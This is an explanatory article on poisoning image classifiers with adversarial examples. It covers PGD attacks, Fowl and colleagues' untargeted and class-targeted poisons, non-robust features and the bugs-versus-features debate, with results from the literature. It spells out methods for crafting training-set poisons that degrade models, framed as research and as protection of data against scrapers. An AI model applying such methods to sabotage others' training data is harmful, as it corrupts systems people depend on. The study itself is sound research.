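# Why adversarial examples make effective training poisons: targeted and untargeted attacks and non-robust features

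## What does it mean to poison a training set with adversarial examples?

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves badly. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, changed very slightly so that an already trained model misclassifies it. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, because poisoning happens before training and adversarial examples are used after it. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) combined them in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They turned every picture in a standard image dataset into an adversarial example, kept the original labels, and trained new networks on the result. The new networks fitted the altered pictures almost perfectly, but most of them classified ordinary pictures less accurately than random guessing would.

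This is odd because the training data looks correct to a person. A picture of a dog is still labeled "dog". The leading explanation is that the faint changes contain usable evidence for some other class, and the network learns to associate that evidence with the label "dog".

### Computing an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could make a second network trained on different data misclassify the image too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such changes as small but intentionally worst-case, meaning that the attacker searches for the change that does the most harm within a fixed limit.

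That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). A colour image stores three brightness values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. With the usual budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 image can change at once. Papers call this an "ℓ∞ bound", meaning a bound on the largest change to any single value.

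To search, the attacker needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and can use the training loss. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it.

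The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the direction in which to move each pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. It runs as follows:

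1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value of the current image.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit. This is the "projection".
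5. Return to step 2 with the new image, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, x for the original image, y for its label and L for the loss, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and Π is the projection. (The word "descent" survives from ordinary optimisation. Here the attacker climbs, which amounts to descending on the negative of the loss.)

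PGD isn't guaranteed to find the perturbation that raises the loss most, because the loss has many separate local maxima within the perturbation budget. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different points but very similar losses, so a single run usually reaches about as high a loss as any other.

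The same authors also used PGD as a defence, called adversarial training. It is easy to confuse with this attack because in both cases the network trains on adversarial examples with correct labels. But adversarial training recomputes the perturbations throughout training against the current network, so the network has to classify correctly everywhere within the budget. A victim of poisoning trains on one perturbation per image, computed beforehand against another network, and Fowl and colleagues point out that it only has to fit that one perturbation.

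### The poisoner and the victim

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates poisoning that degrades a model indiscriminately from poisoning that changes its output on a few chosen inputs. NIST calls the first kind availability poisoning because it makes the model unavailable for practical use. The attack of Fowl and colleagues is of this kind. It is also a clean-label attack in NIST's terms, since the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels.

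The threat model specifies what the poisoner and the victim can each do and know. The poisoner may perturb every training image within the budget but may not change any labels, and does not know the victim's architecture, initialisation, or training routine. The victim then trains a network from scratch on the poisoned images. The lower this network's accuracy on clean (unperturbed) test images, the more successful the poisoner is.

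In many settings, an attacker is unlikely to have access to the whole training set, but Fowl and colleagues have in mind a case where the "attacker" owns the data. A social media company could perturb its users' photographs before showing them, so that anyone who scrapes the site collects pictures that look fine but are useless for training. The company is then protecting the photographs from the scraper, so the moral roles are roughly the reverse of what "poisoner" and "victim" suggest. Others have since developed the idea under the name "unlearnable examples", and a recent survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, places Fowl and colleagues' 2021 attack at the beginning of that line of work.

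Even a data owner cannot safely assume that all the training data will be poisoned, because a scraper can mix in pictures from elsewhere. Yu and Sakuma (2025) found in *Beyond Full Poisoning* that existing availability attacks lose much of their effect when as little as 20% of the training data is clean. They contrast this with attacks that target particular test images or plant a hidden trigger, which typically need to alter less than a tenth of the data.

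### The objective, and why nobody solves it directly

What the poisoner wants is easy to write down. Let $x_i$ be the training images in a dataset $\mathcal{T}$, $y_i$ their labels and $\delta_i$ the perturbations. Let F be the network and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution that supplies clean images. The poisoner would like to solve

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L\big(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y\big)\right]$$

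$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{T}} L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

In the lower line, the victim picks the weights that best fit the perturbed images. In the upper line, the poisoner picks the perturbations that make those weights do worst on clean images. This is called a bi-level problem, and each level depends on the other.

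For simple models, the lower problem has an exact solution, which early poisoning work relied on. Deep networks have no such solution, so for each gradient step on the perturbations, the poisoner would have to run the victim's entire training and then trace the effect of every pixel back through every weight update. Fowl and colleagues call this intractable.

That description was fair in 2021 but now needs some qualification. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note that the naive method would store terabytes of intermediate results even for MNIST, a toy collection of handwritten digits. Their method, REPLAY, keeps only a few snapshots of the training run and recomputes the stretches between them as needed. Memory then grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the gradient is exact. At first the gradient was still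 of little use because it was often infinite for standard training routines, so they modified the routine to make the trained model vary smoothly with small changes in the data.

They then attacked the upper objective directly and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, from 92% to 78%. The same poisons still reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% when inserted into an unmodified training routine.

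Those numbers come from an attack with different rules from the 2021 one, so they are not a weaker version of that result. Engstrom and colleagues altered only 2.5% of the images, but they did not keep the changes small, and their attacker can change labels and knows the victim's learning algorithm. Their work therefore weakens the claim that the problem is "intractable", but it does not solve the problem as stated above, where the changes must be faint and the victim's training routine is unknown.

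### Two replacements

Fowl and colleagues avoid the difficulty by leaving the victim network out of the computation. They train one network, called the crafting network, on clean data, freeze its weights at θ\*, and compute adversarial examples against it. The attack has two versions, which differ in how the perturbation is meant to change the crafting network's output.

The untargeted attack raises the loss on the true label:

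$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{T}} L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big).$$

An untargeted attack perturbs each image to make the crafting network misclassify it, without specifying which wrong class the network should choose. For example, the network may classify one dog picture as a cat and another as a horse.

The class-targeted attack lowers the loss on a wrong label that the poisoner has chosen:

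$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{T}} L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big).$$

Here g is the label mapping, a permutation of the classes that sends no class to itself. Every image of class y moves towards the same class g(y), and each class is the target for exactly one other. PGD differs from the untargeted version only in that it uses the gradient of the loss on g(y) and takes steps that decrease this loss. The poisoner uses g(y) only to compute the perturbation and still publishes the image under its true label y.

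Both versions take far less computation than the original problem because the poisoner doesn't have to differentiate through a second training run. The sums also separate into one term per image, so the poisoner can perturb each image independently. This suits a company whose photographs arrive one at a time. Fowl and colleagues ran 250 steps of PGD per image and applied random image transformations during crafting. For CIFAR-10, training the crafting network and computing the poisons took roughly six hours on four graphics cards.

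Neither formula guarantees any harm to a victim. Each one optimizes images to fool the crafting network, which the victim will never use, and doesn't account for what a new network will learn from them. Correctly labelled adversarial examples could plausibly have acted as slightly noisy training data. The attack also requires a network trained on clean data, and normally access to that data. Fowl and colleagues list this as a limitation, though it is a mild one for someone who owns the pictures.

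Researchers use "targeted" in two senses. NIST calls an adversarial-example attack targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong class the model should predict, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. "Targeted poisoning", however, usually means an attack that makes the finished model fail on one or a few chosen test inputs while it works normally on everything else. Yu and Sakuma list this as an "integrity" attack. Like the untargeted version, a class-targeted poison in the sense used here aims to ruin accuracy on test inputs in general, rather than on a chosen image. "Targeted" here describes only how the poisoner computes the perturbation.

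### The two datasets and the mapping

Most of the experiments use one of two image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. ImageNet has over a million larger images in 1,000 classes, which lowers that rate to 0.1%. In Fowl and colleagues' set-up, a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image network) trained on clean data reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they tested the poisons on five victim architectures, four of which differed from that of the network used to craft the poisons.

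For the class-targeted attack they describe g as a random permutation, but on both datasets they in fact used a plain shift: label i goes to label i+3, with the count starting again from zero at the end. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes from 0 to 9 in alphabetical order, so the shift has nothing to do with which things look alike. Written out, it gives

airplane → cat → frog → truck → bird → dog → ship → automobile → deer → horse → airplane.

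The attack nudges the pixels of each class's pictures towards the next class, in a single loop through all ten classes. For example, it nudges cat pictures towards "frog" and frog pictures towards "truck". The pictures keep their original labels, "cat" and "frog".

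## What are non-robust features, and what is the evidence for them?

When the class-targeted attack nudges a frog picture towards "truck", the crafting network classifies the result as a truck. A different network might not be able to learn anything about trucks from the same picture, because the perturbation might exploit only a quirk of the crafting network and be noise to any other.

Until 2019, researchers mostly saw adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the very large number of pixel values or by statistical accidents in the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary image datasets contain what they called non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but that people cannot see and a tiny perturbation can reverse. A network trained for accuracy learns these patterns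 because they help it predict the class, and an attacker then changes them.

### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, labeled y = +1 or y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into one number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. They shift and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, which makes different features comparable.

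A feature is *ρ-useful* if it correlates with the label on clean data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho,\qquad \rho>0.$$

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so its average measures how well the feature predicts the label.

A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst perturbation of each image:

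$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0.$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, and "min" picks the one that lowers the product most.

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even with γ = 0. It predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can make it predict the opposite.

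In an invented example, a dataset has equal numbers of dog pictures (y = +1) and cat pictures (y = −1), and a perturbation can change each pixel value by up to eight brightness levels. The middle of the picture is 40 levels brighter than average in every dog picture and 40 levels darker in every cat picture. After scaling, this brightness feature, f(x), is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, so y·f(x) averages 1. Eight levels are a fifth of 40, so the worst perturbation lowers the average only to 0.8, and the feature is robust.

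Now suppose that the background of every dog picture also contains a faint grid whose pixels alternate between one level too bright and one level too dark, and that every cat picture contains the same grid with bright and dark swapped. Scaled in the same way, the grid feature is also +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, so its usefulness is again 1. But eight levels are enough to subtract the grid eight times, which takes the average from 1 to −7. The grid predicts the class as well as the brightness does, but it is non-robust, and a person would not notice it.

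Nothing in ordinary training favors the brightness. In the model that Ilyas and colleagues use, a classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of features. The training loss falls as this sum becomes more correlated with the label, regardless of whether the correlation would survive a perturbation. Adversarial training does take this into account.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case that can be solved exactly. The two classes are Gaussians with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier predicts the sign of $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so if the coordinates are independent, it weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the first coordinate has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second is the better predictor, since its mean is two standard deviations from zero and the first coordinate's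 is only one. The weights are 1 and 40, so a typical positive example scores 1 + 4 = 5. An attacker who lowers the second coordinate by 0.2 changes the score to 1 − 4 = −3, which flips the prediction. The same change to the first coordinate would only lower the score to 4.8. They prove that adversarial training still learns the correct means here, but blends the covariance with the identity matrix. In effect, it treats the second coordinate as noisier than it is, and so relies on it less.

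So non-robust features can exist in principle, but whether photographs contain them has to be tested. No one can list the features of a photograph and sort them by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to sort them.

### A training set built from a robust network

Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 and leave the robust ones. It used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

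1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. For each training image x, record g(x), the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. The last layer classifies from these numbers alone, so they contain every feature the network uses.
3. Take another training image at random, and change its pixels by gradient descent until its activations are close to g(x). In symbols, find the image $x_r$ that minimises $\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$.
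4. Put $x_r$ into the new training set with the label of x.

The random starting image matters because its class is unrelated to the label it ends up with. Whatever the descent leaves unchanged in that image therefore doesn't help predict the label, on average. As Ilyas and colleagues state, this assumes that the descent leaves unchanged any features the robust network doesn't use.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network instead of the robust one. They then trained new networks on each set without adversarial training and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

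The budget in these experiments limits a perturbation's ℓ2 size, which is the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. If a perturbation of size 0.5 is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by about 2.3 brightness levels. A poison may change every value by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. "Robust accuracy" is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker perturbs them within the budget.

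| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust set produced a network that resists some attacks, although nothing in the training routine was designed to produce resistance. The vulnerability of ordinary networks therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method. Networks with different architectures from the one used to build the sets gave the same results, so the images don't merely encode one network's weights.

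The control images tend to look like the random images they started from, so most of the labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.68% of clean test images correctly, but it had no resistance to adversarial attacks at the larger budget.

The robust set has held up less well than the control. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a limit on each pixel value instead of an ℓ2 budget. A network trained on the robust set kept 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, the budget that matters for poisoning. At 8/255, the control network also scored 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues note that two earlier groups had seen the same gap.

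Ilyas and colleagues had attributed their own, smaller gap to imperfect generalisation and to differences between the altered images and natural ones. Crawford and colleagues think that the non-robust features come back. They see a robust feature as built from many useful non-robust ones, so a network trained in the ordinary way on "robust" images can still find and rely on the fragile parts. To check this, they ran the filtering procedure again, using the network trained on the robust set as the filter. The resulting images resembled the non-robust control images more than the robust set. If they are right, filtering a dataset in this way weakens non-robust features without removing them. This limits what we can conclude from the robust set, but it does little to weaken the claim that useful non-robust features exist, and if anything it implies that they are harder to avoid.

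### Relabelling with a random class

The control set has a weakness as evidence about adversarial examples, because the procedure put no limit on how far an image could move from its starting point. The second experiment used only small adversarial perturbations. For an image x of class y, Ilyas and colleagues chose a class t and ran 100 steps of PGD against an ordinarily trained network C to make it predict t:

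$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=\underset{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L_C(x',t),$$

with ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They then labelled the perturbed image t, trained a new network on the relabelled images, and tested it on clean images with their true labels. Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison consists of images made in much the same way, except that they keep the label y.

To a person, this training set looks mislabelled. One picture of a horse is labelled "ship", and the next is labelled "frog". If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the network C, a new network could perhaps fit the training set by learning those quirks, but they would not help it classify natural images. The central point of *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same authors' reply to critics, is that a classifier that learned a pattern with no value on natural images would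 not generalise to them.

When t was a class chosen at random for each image, the new network classified 63.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data. On restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect", the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. The perturbation budget there was an ℓ2 norm of 3. The CIFAR-10 result is easier to interpret because the nine restricted ImageNet groups are very unequal in size, with the dog group containing 118 of the 203 original classes.

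The CIFAR-10 network also scored 55% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images, so the result doesn't depend on peculiarities of the standard test set. In 2026 Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% when they repeated the random-target experiment on CIFAR-10, almost the original figure.

#### Robust feature leakage

The new network must have learned from the perturbations, since nothing else in the images matched the labels. This doesn't prove that it learned non-robust features, because, as Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage*, PGD might also push robust features slightly towards the target class, and a network could learn from that.

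In the dog-and-cat example with random labels, the brightness of the middle of the picture is at first uncorrelated with the label, since half of the bright pictures are labelled "dog" and half "cat". But an attack towards "dog" can brighten the middle by eight levels, and an attack towards "cat" can darken it by eight. The average product of label and feature then rises from 0 to 0.2. This signal is weak but has the right sign, and on clean pictures the same feature separates the classes perfectly. A network could therefore learn a robust feature from perturbations too small to reverse it. Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem with a very similar cat-and-dog feature in their 2019 reply, and call the concern valid.

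Goh measured the size of this effect. He trained a linear model on CIFAR-10 to be robust and took its ten features, one per class. Because one can calculate exactly how a perturbation changes a linear feature, he could certify these features as robust to perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on the random-target images using only these ten features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images.

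Goh compares this with 88%, which is the accuracy for restricted ImageNet. The matching CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.3%, which makes the leak look more serious than he suggests. However, guessing gives 10%, so the leaked features added about 13 points in his test. He calls his number a weak lower bound because nonlinear robust features could leak more.

Another result in the original paper fits with this. Ilyas and colleagues also built a random-target set by attacking an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations rarely change that network's prediction, so they should contain few non-robust features for the target class. A new network trained on this set still reached 25.2% accuracy. Leaked robust features are a plausible source of that accuracy, though Ilyas and colleagues don't test for it.

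The leakage problem also affects a more recent extension to medicine. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images, with a budget of 4/255 per pixel value. Their networks scored well above chance on all five. On PathMNIST, which contains microscope images of tissue, the accuracy was 59.24%, where guessing gives 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, it was 81.62% against 50%. (These are averages over the classes, because some classes have many more images than others.)

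Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, which Goh had shown let robust features through, so their inference that the networks must be using non-robust features alone is too strong. Their other results give it some support. Adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features, lowered accuracy on PathMNIST from 88.55% to 76.08%, as one would expect if those features are useful. When they blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, the accuracy of the networks trained on relabelled images fell to only marginally above chance on most of the sets. They tested only one kind of convolutional network on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and they say they have yet to check other kinds of model and higher resolutions.

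### Relabelling with a fixed class

Ilyas and colleagues also ran a second version of the experiment that avoids this problem. They always set t to the class after the image's own, so that t = y + 1, with the last class going to the first, instead of drawing t at random. Fowl and colleagues used the same kind of label mapping, with a shift of three.

On CIFAR-10 the shift sends cats to "deer" and deer to "dog", so every training image labelled "deer" is a picture of a cat with a faint perturbation towards "deer". A new network can learn to label cat shapes as "deer", or it can learn the faint deer pattern. Both rules fit the training set, but on a clean picture of a deer, a network that learned shapes predicts "dog", because deer pictures had that label in training, while a network that learned the faint patterns predicts "deer".

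In the random-target set the robust features are close to useless, but here they are strongly predictive and lead to the wrong answer at test time. The authors write the aim as follows, with t for the assigned label and $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{det}}$ for the new data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{\mathrm{det}}}\left[t\cdot f(x)\right]\;\begin{cases}>0 & \text{if } f \text{ is useful but non-robust on the original data,}\\ <0 & \text{if } f \text{ is robustly useful on the original data.}\end{cases}$$

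The invented example gives the numbers for the two-class case, where a fixed mapping simply swaps the labels. If the attack uses its whole budget on both features, the average product of assigned label and feature is:

| Feature | Original data | Random targets | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (robust) | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Faint grid (non-robust) | 1 | 8 | 7 |

The last column still includes the 0.2 push that caused the leakage, but the −1 from swapping the labels outweighs it. Any use of the brightness now lowers the network's accuracy on clean images.

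Networks trained on the fixed-target sets classified 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 64.4% of clean restricted ImageNet images correctly, even though the visible content of every training picture pointed to a wrong class. The CIFAR-10 network also scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1. These results deserve more weight than the higher accuracies for random targets, because Goh's linear classifier, restricted to robust features, scored only 6.81% when he trained it on the fixed-target set. This is below chance, as expected if robust features point to the wrong class. Goh found no evidence of leakage in this set and considered it plausible that non-robust features produce most of the accuracy.

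Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the network classified images by their visible shapes instead. They shifted the labels of the clean test images in the same way, so that "dog" counted as the correct answer for a deer, and the network scored 16.2%. It gave the true class far more often than the shifted one, although the remaining 40% of its answers were neither. When they built the fixed-target set by attacking an adversarially trained network, the new network scored only 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. With few non-robust features to learn from, it learned to match the visible shapes to the shifted labels.

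Crawford and colleagues got 33.4% accuracy when they replicated the fixed-target experiment. This is about ten points below the original result, a much larger difference than for random targets, but still more than three times the accuracy of guessing.

The fixed-target result also addresses a gap in the definition of useful, non-robust features. In a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) constructed features that meet the definition only because they add a robust feature that predicts the class to a fragile one that predicts nothing. An attacker can reverse the sum by changing the fragile part. Engstrom and colleagues accepted in their reply that the formal definition allows such mixtures. But if all real non-robust features were of this kind, the attack would change only the fragile part, and the new network would learn to associate the predictive part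 with the wrong label. It would then do badly on clean images. Its 43.7% accuracy on them shows that at least some non-robust features are predictive in themselves, which the definition does not require.

### Theoretical results

Two later papers prove, for simple networks, that learning from mislabelled adversarial examples can work. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on samples at right angles to one another. They showed that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise. Under mild conditions, the new network's decision boundary also matches that of a network trained on ordinary samples, except in certain regions.

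Photographs have a lot in common, so orthogonal samples are a poor model of them. A second paper by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops the orthogonality assumption. Its results hold for any data distribution but require very wide two-layer networks. These proofs help explain the 2019 findings, but they don't show how much of the accuracy of a deep network such as a ResNet-50 comes from non-robust features. The fixed-target experiment is still better evidence on that question.

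### Why perturbations transfer between networks

The poison depends on perturbations transferring from the crafting network to the victim. Researchers had known since Szegedy and colleagues' work that adversarial examples often transfer, and non-robust features offer a reason. If the fragile patterns belong to the data, networks trained separately on similar data will tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that changes those patterns will fool all of these networks.

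Ilyas and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea by training five different architectures on the fixed-target set, which was built by attacking a ResNet-50. If an architecture tends to learn the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50, it should do well on clean images after this training, and ordinary networks of that architecture should be easy to fool with adversarial examples computed against the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from the fixed-target set were also the ones to which attacks transferred more often. This was still true when an attack counted as successful only if the second network predicted the attacker's chosen class.

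Five architectures are a small sample, and the correlation could have other causes. For example, some architectures might be better at picking up faint patterns of any kind. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, makes the link more convincing by testing the opposite case. He made adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and a new network could not learn useful features from them. When Engstrom and colleagues added his set to their plot of accuracy against transfer, it fell on the trend line. Crawford and colleagues later repeated his construction on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on clean images dropped from 62.0% to 11.3% with random targets and from 33.4% to 7.8% with fixed targets.

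## Do all adversarial perturbations carry real features?

The fixed-target experiment shows that some adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict the class of clean images, but not that all of them do. A network can also misclassify an image because its decision boundary has an accidental kink nearby that other networks trained on the same data don't share. In this debate, a "bug" is a perturbation that exploits such a kink. Critics of the feature account have asked how common bugs are, and whether non-robust features should be called features at all.

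### Perturbations built to carry nothing

Nakkiran built his non-transferable perturbations by changing the loss that PGD minimises. He reasoned that an ordinary PGD step mixes two things. An attack that pushes a dog picture towards "airplane" may make the picture bluer, because airplanes usually appear against blue sky, and any network could learn from that. The rest of the step exploits accidents of the attacked network. To keep only the accidents, he trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and minimised

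$$L\big(F(x'),t\big)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L\big(F_i(x'),y\big),$$

where F is the attacked network, the $F_i$ are the other ten, t is the target class and y the true class. The loss is low when F predicts the target while the other ten still predict the truth. Making the dog bluer would help with F but would also mislead the other ten, so the search tends to avoid it.

With a budget of 8/255, plain PGD fooled F on 99.6% of images, and Nakkiran's version fooled it on 98.6%. He then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not among the ten. It predicted the target class for 52.1% of the PGD images and 0.8% of Nakkiran's.

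He also repeated the fixed-target experiment and, like Ilyas and colleagues, scored each new network on both the true labels and the shifted ones, which it would match if it had learned the visible shapes:

| Perturbations in the training set | True class | Shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferable, 8/255 per pixel value | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
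| Non-transferable, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on the non-transferable images learned the shapes and almost nothing else. With plain PGD at 8/255, the usual budget in poisoning, the network followed the visible shapes more often than the perturbations, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' network had done the opposite. The two results don't contradict each other, because Nakkiran used different budgets and ran only 10 steps of PGD, while Ilyas and colleagues ran 100. But they suggest that how much a new network can learn from a perturbation depends on the details of the attack.

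Nakkiran went further and built a dataset in which, he argued, no feature is fragile. Every image is either all black or all white, with a little random noise on each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. The fragility came from fitting the wrong labels, which forces the network's output to change steeply between neighbouring images.

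Engstrom and colleagues accepted all of this in their reply. They had not meant to rule out adversarial examples that are bugs, and they cited earlier proofs that overfitting to a finite sample can produce them. They claimed that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the vulnerability, so fixing the bugs would not eliminate it. Nakkiran's perturbations are not a counterexample to that claim, because he had to search for them with a loss designed to exclude anything that other networks respond to. Nobody measured in 2019 how often an ordinary attack exploits a bug by accident.

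### How often an ordinary attack finds a bug

To measure whether a perturbation carries real features, Crawford and colleagues checked whether it changes other networks' predictions. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same architecture and training routine but different starting weights, and averaged the four networks' class probabilities. They compared the averages for the original and adversarial images using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. They then divided this distance by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. The score is 1 if the perturbation changes the average as much as switching from a real cat to a real truck would. A score of 0 means that the average doesn't change and the perturbation is a bug of the attacked network.

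They attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD towards a chosen class and counted only the attacks that succeeded:

| Budget | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.05 | Score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With a tiny perturbation budget, most successful attacks are close to pure bugs, but at 8/255 almost none are. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the shift happens at larger budgets. There, 10.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 at 8/255, and 1.2% did at 16/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than changing a non-robust feature, but that gradient-based attacks tend to change features when the budget is large enough.

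A score of 0.10 in the table is a low threshold, since it means only a tenth of the difference between two real classes. Crawford and colleagues also expect a continuum between bugs and features. Nakkiran's transfer rate of 52.1% at the same budget is a stricter measure, because it requires a new network to predict exactly the target class. The score also depends on the assumption that networks trained from different starting weights agree on everything that comes from the data. If all five networks shared a quirk of their architecture, it would count as a feature.

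Two further experiments suggest that the score does separate different kinds of perturbation. The first altered adversarial images with random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes, the same alterations used in training the network. The network still assigned ordinary PGD images, made with a budget of 16/255, to their target class 95.1% of the time. For images made by Nakkiran's method, it did so only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases it returned to the correct class.

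The other experiment used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.10 from 39.6% to 16.2% at a budget of 3/255. But the smallest change that altered non-robust features stayed the same on average, at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 3.3/255), compared with 0.051 (13/255) for an adversarially trained network. The method therefore removed many of the bugs but left the fragile features as they were, which suggests that the two are different weaknesses.

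### Interference between features

Another explanation is that adversarial examples come from the way networks store features. A layer with n numbers has room for only n directions that don't overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that store more than n features by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works as long as the features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs, because the overlaps then rarely add up. Interference is the false signal that one feature causes in the reading of another.

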